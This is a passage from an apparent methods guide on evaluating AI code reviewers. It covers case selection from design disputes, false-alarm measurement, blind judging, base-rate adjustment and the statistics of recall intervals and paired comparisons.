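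For architectural fit, the team can follow DesignReviewBench and use changes whose design the author revised after a discussion among reviewers. It should hide the discussion, the revised code and any resulting decision record. Two additions to the published method seem worthwhile. The team could include disputes in which it kept the original design, so that a reviewer gains nothing by always demanding a different one. It could also repeat the test with the decision record restored, to see whether writing decisions down helps this reviewer.

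To measure false alarms, the team can use merged changes that have needed no repair for about a year, though some may still contain defects. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a model reviewer flagged 20 of 150 programs that had passed all their hidden tests. When the researchers ran the inputs named in the findings, two programs gave a different result from the reference solution and nine gave the same result. The other nine findings named no usable input.

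People who know the code should judge each finding without being told which reviewer made it, as in METR's blind review of changes. They could sort findings into wrong, real but not worth fixing, and worth fixing. This would also measure how well each reviewer judges which problems matter.

If half the test cases are faulty, rejections will look more reliable than they would in daily work, where faults are less common, so the results need some adjustment. Farrag calculates that if 30% of programs were faulty, 12.1% of the models' rejections under the explain-and-fix prompt would be of correct code. If 10% were faulty, the figure would be 34.7%. Before the final correction of the labels, the figure for the 10% case would have been 59.2%, so a few wrong labels can change a team's decision.

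Each reviewer should also review every case more than once. When Farrag repeated 167 reviews that had rejected a program labelled correct, 28 of the rejections became acceptances. A team that adjusts its prompts after seeing the results should set some cases aside for a final check.

### How many cases are enough?

DesignLore, with GPT-5.6 Luna, had a recall of about 0.41 on DesignReviewBench's 79 trade-offs. Its score included half points, but treating each case as a simple hit or miss gives a good idea of the uncertainty:

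standard error = √(0.41 × 0.59 / 79) ≈ 0.055

95% interval ≈ 0.41 ± 1.96 × 0.055 ≈ 0.30 to 0.52

On a new set of 79 similar cases, the same system might find anywhere from under a third to about half of the trade-offs. Narrowing the range to five percentage points either way would take about 370 cases. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation leaves out mistakes by the judges, differences between runs and the possibility that another project's disputes are harder.

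Few teams have 370 documented design disputes. With 40 cases, a measured recall of 50% means the true recall is plausibly between about 35% and 65%. That is precise enough to rule out a very poor reviewer but not to rank two similar ones. Similarly, a reviewer that raises no false alarms on 60 clean changes could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 5%.

A comparison of two reviewers is more precise when both review the same cases, because only the cases on which they differ matter. Suppose that, out of 79 cases, reviewer A finds 12 problems that reviewer B misses, and B finds 8 that A misses. A is ahead by 4, but the standard error of that difference is √(12 + 8), or about 4.5, so the lead could easily be luck. If the split were 18 to 2, the lead would be 16 with the same standard error, and the team could be fairly confident that A finds more of these problems.
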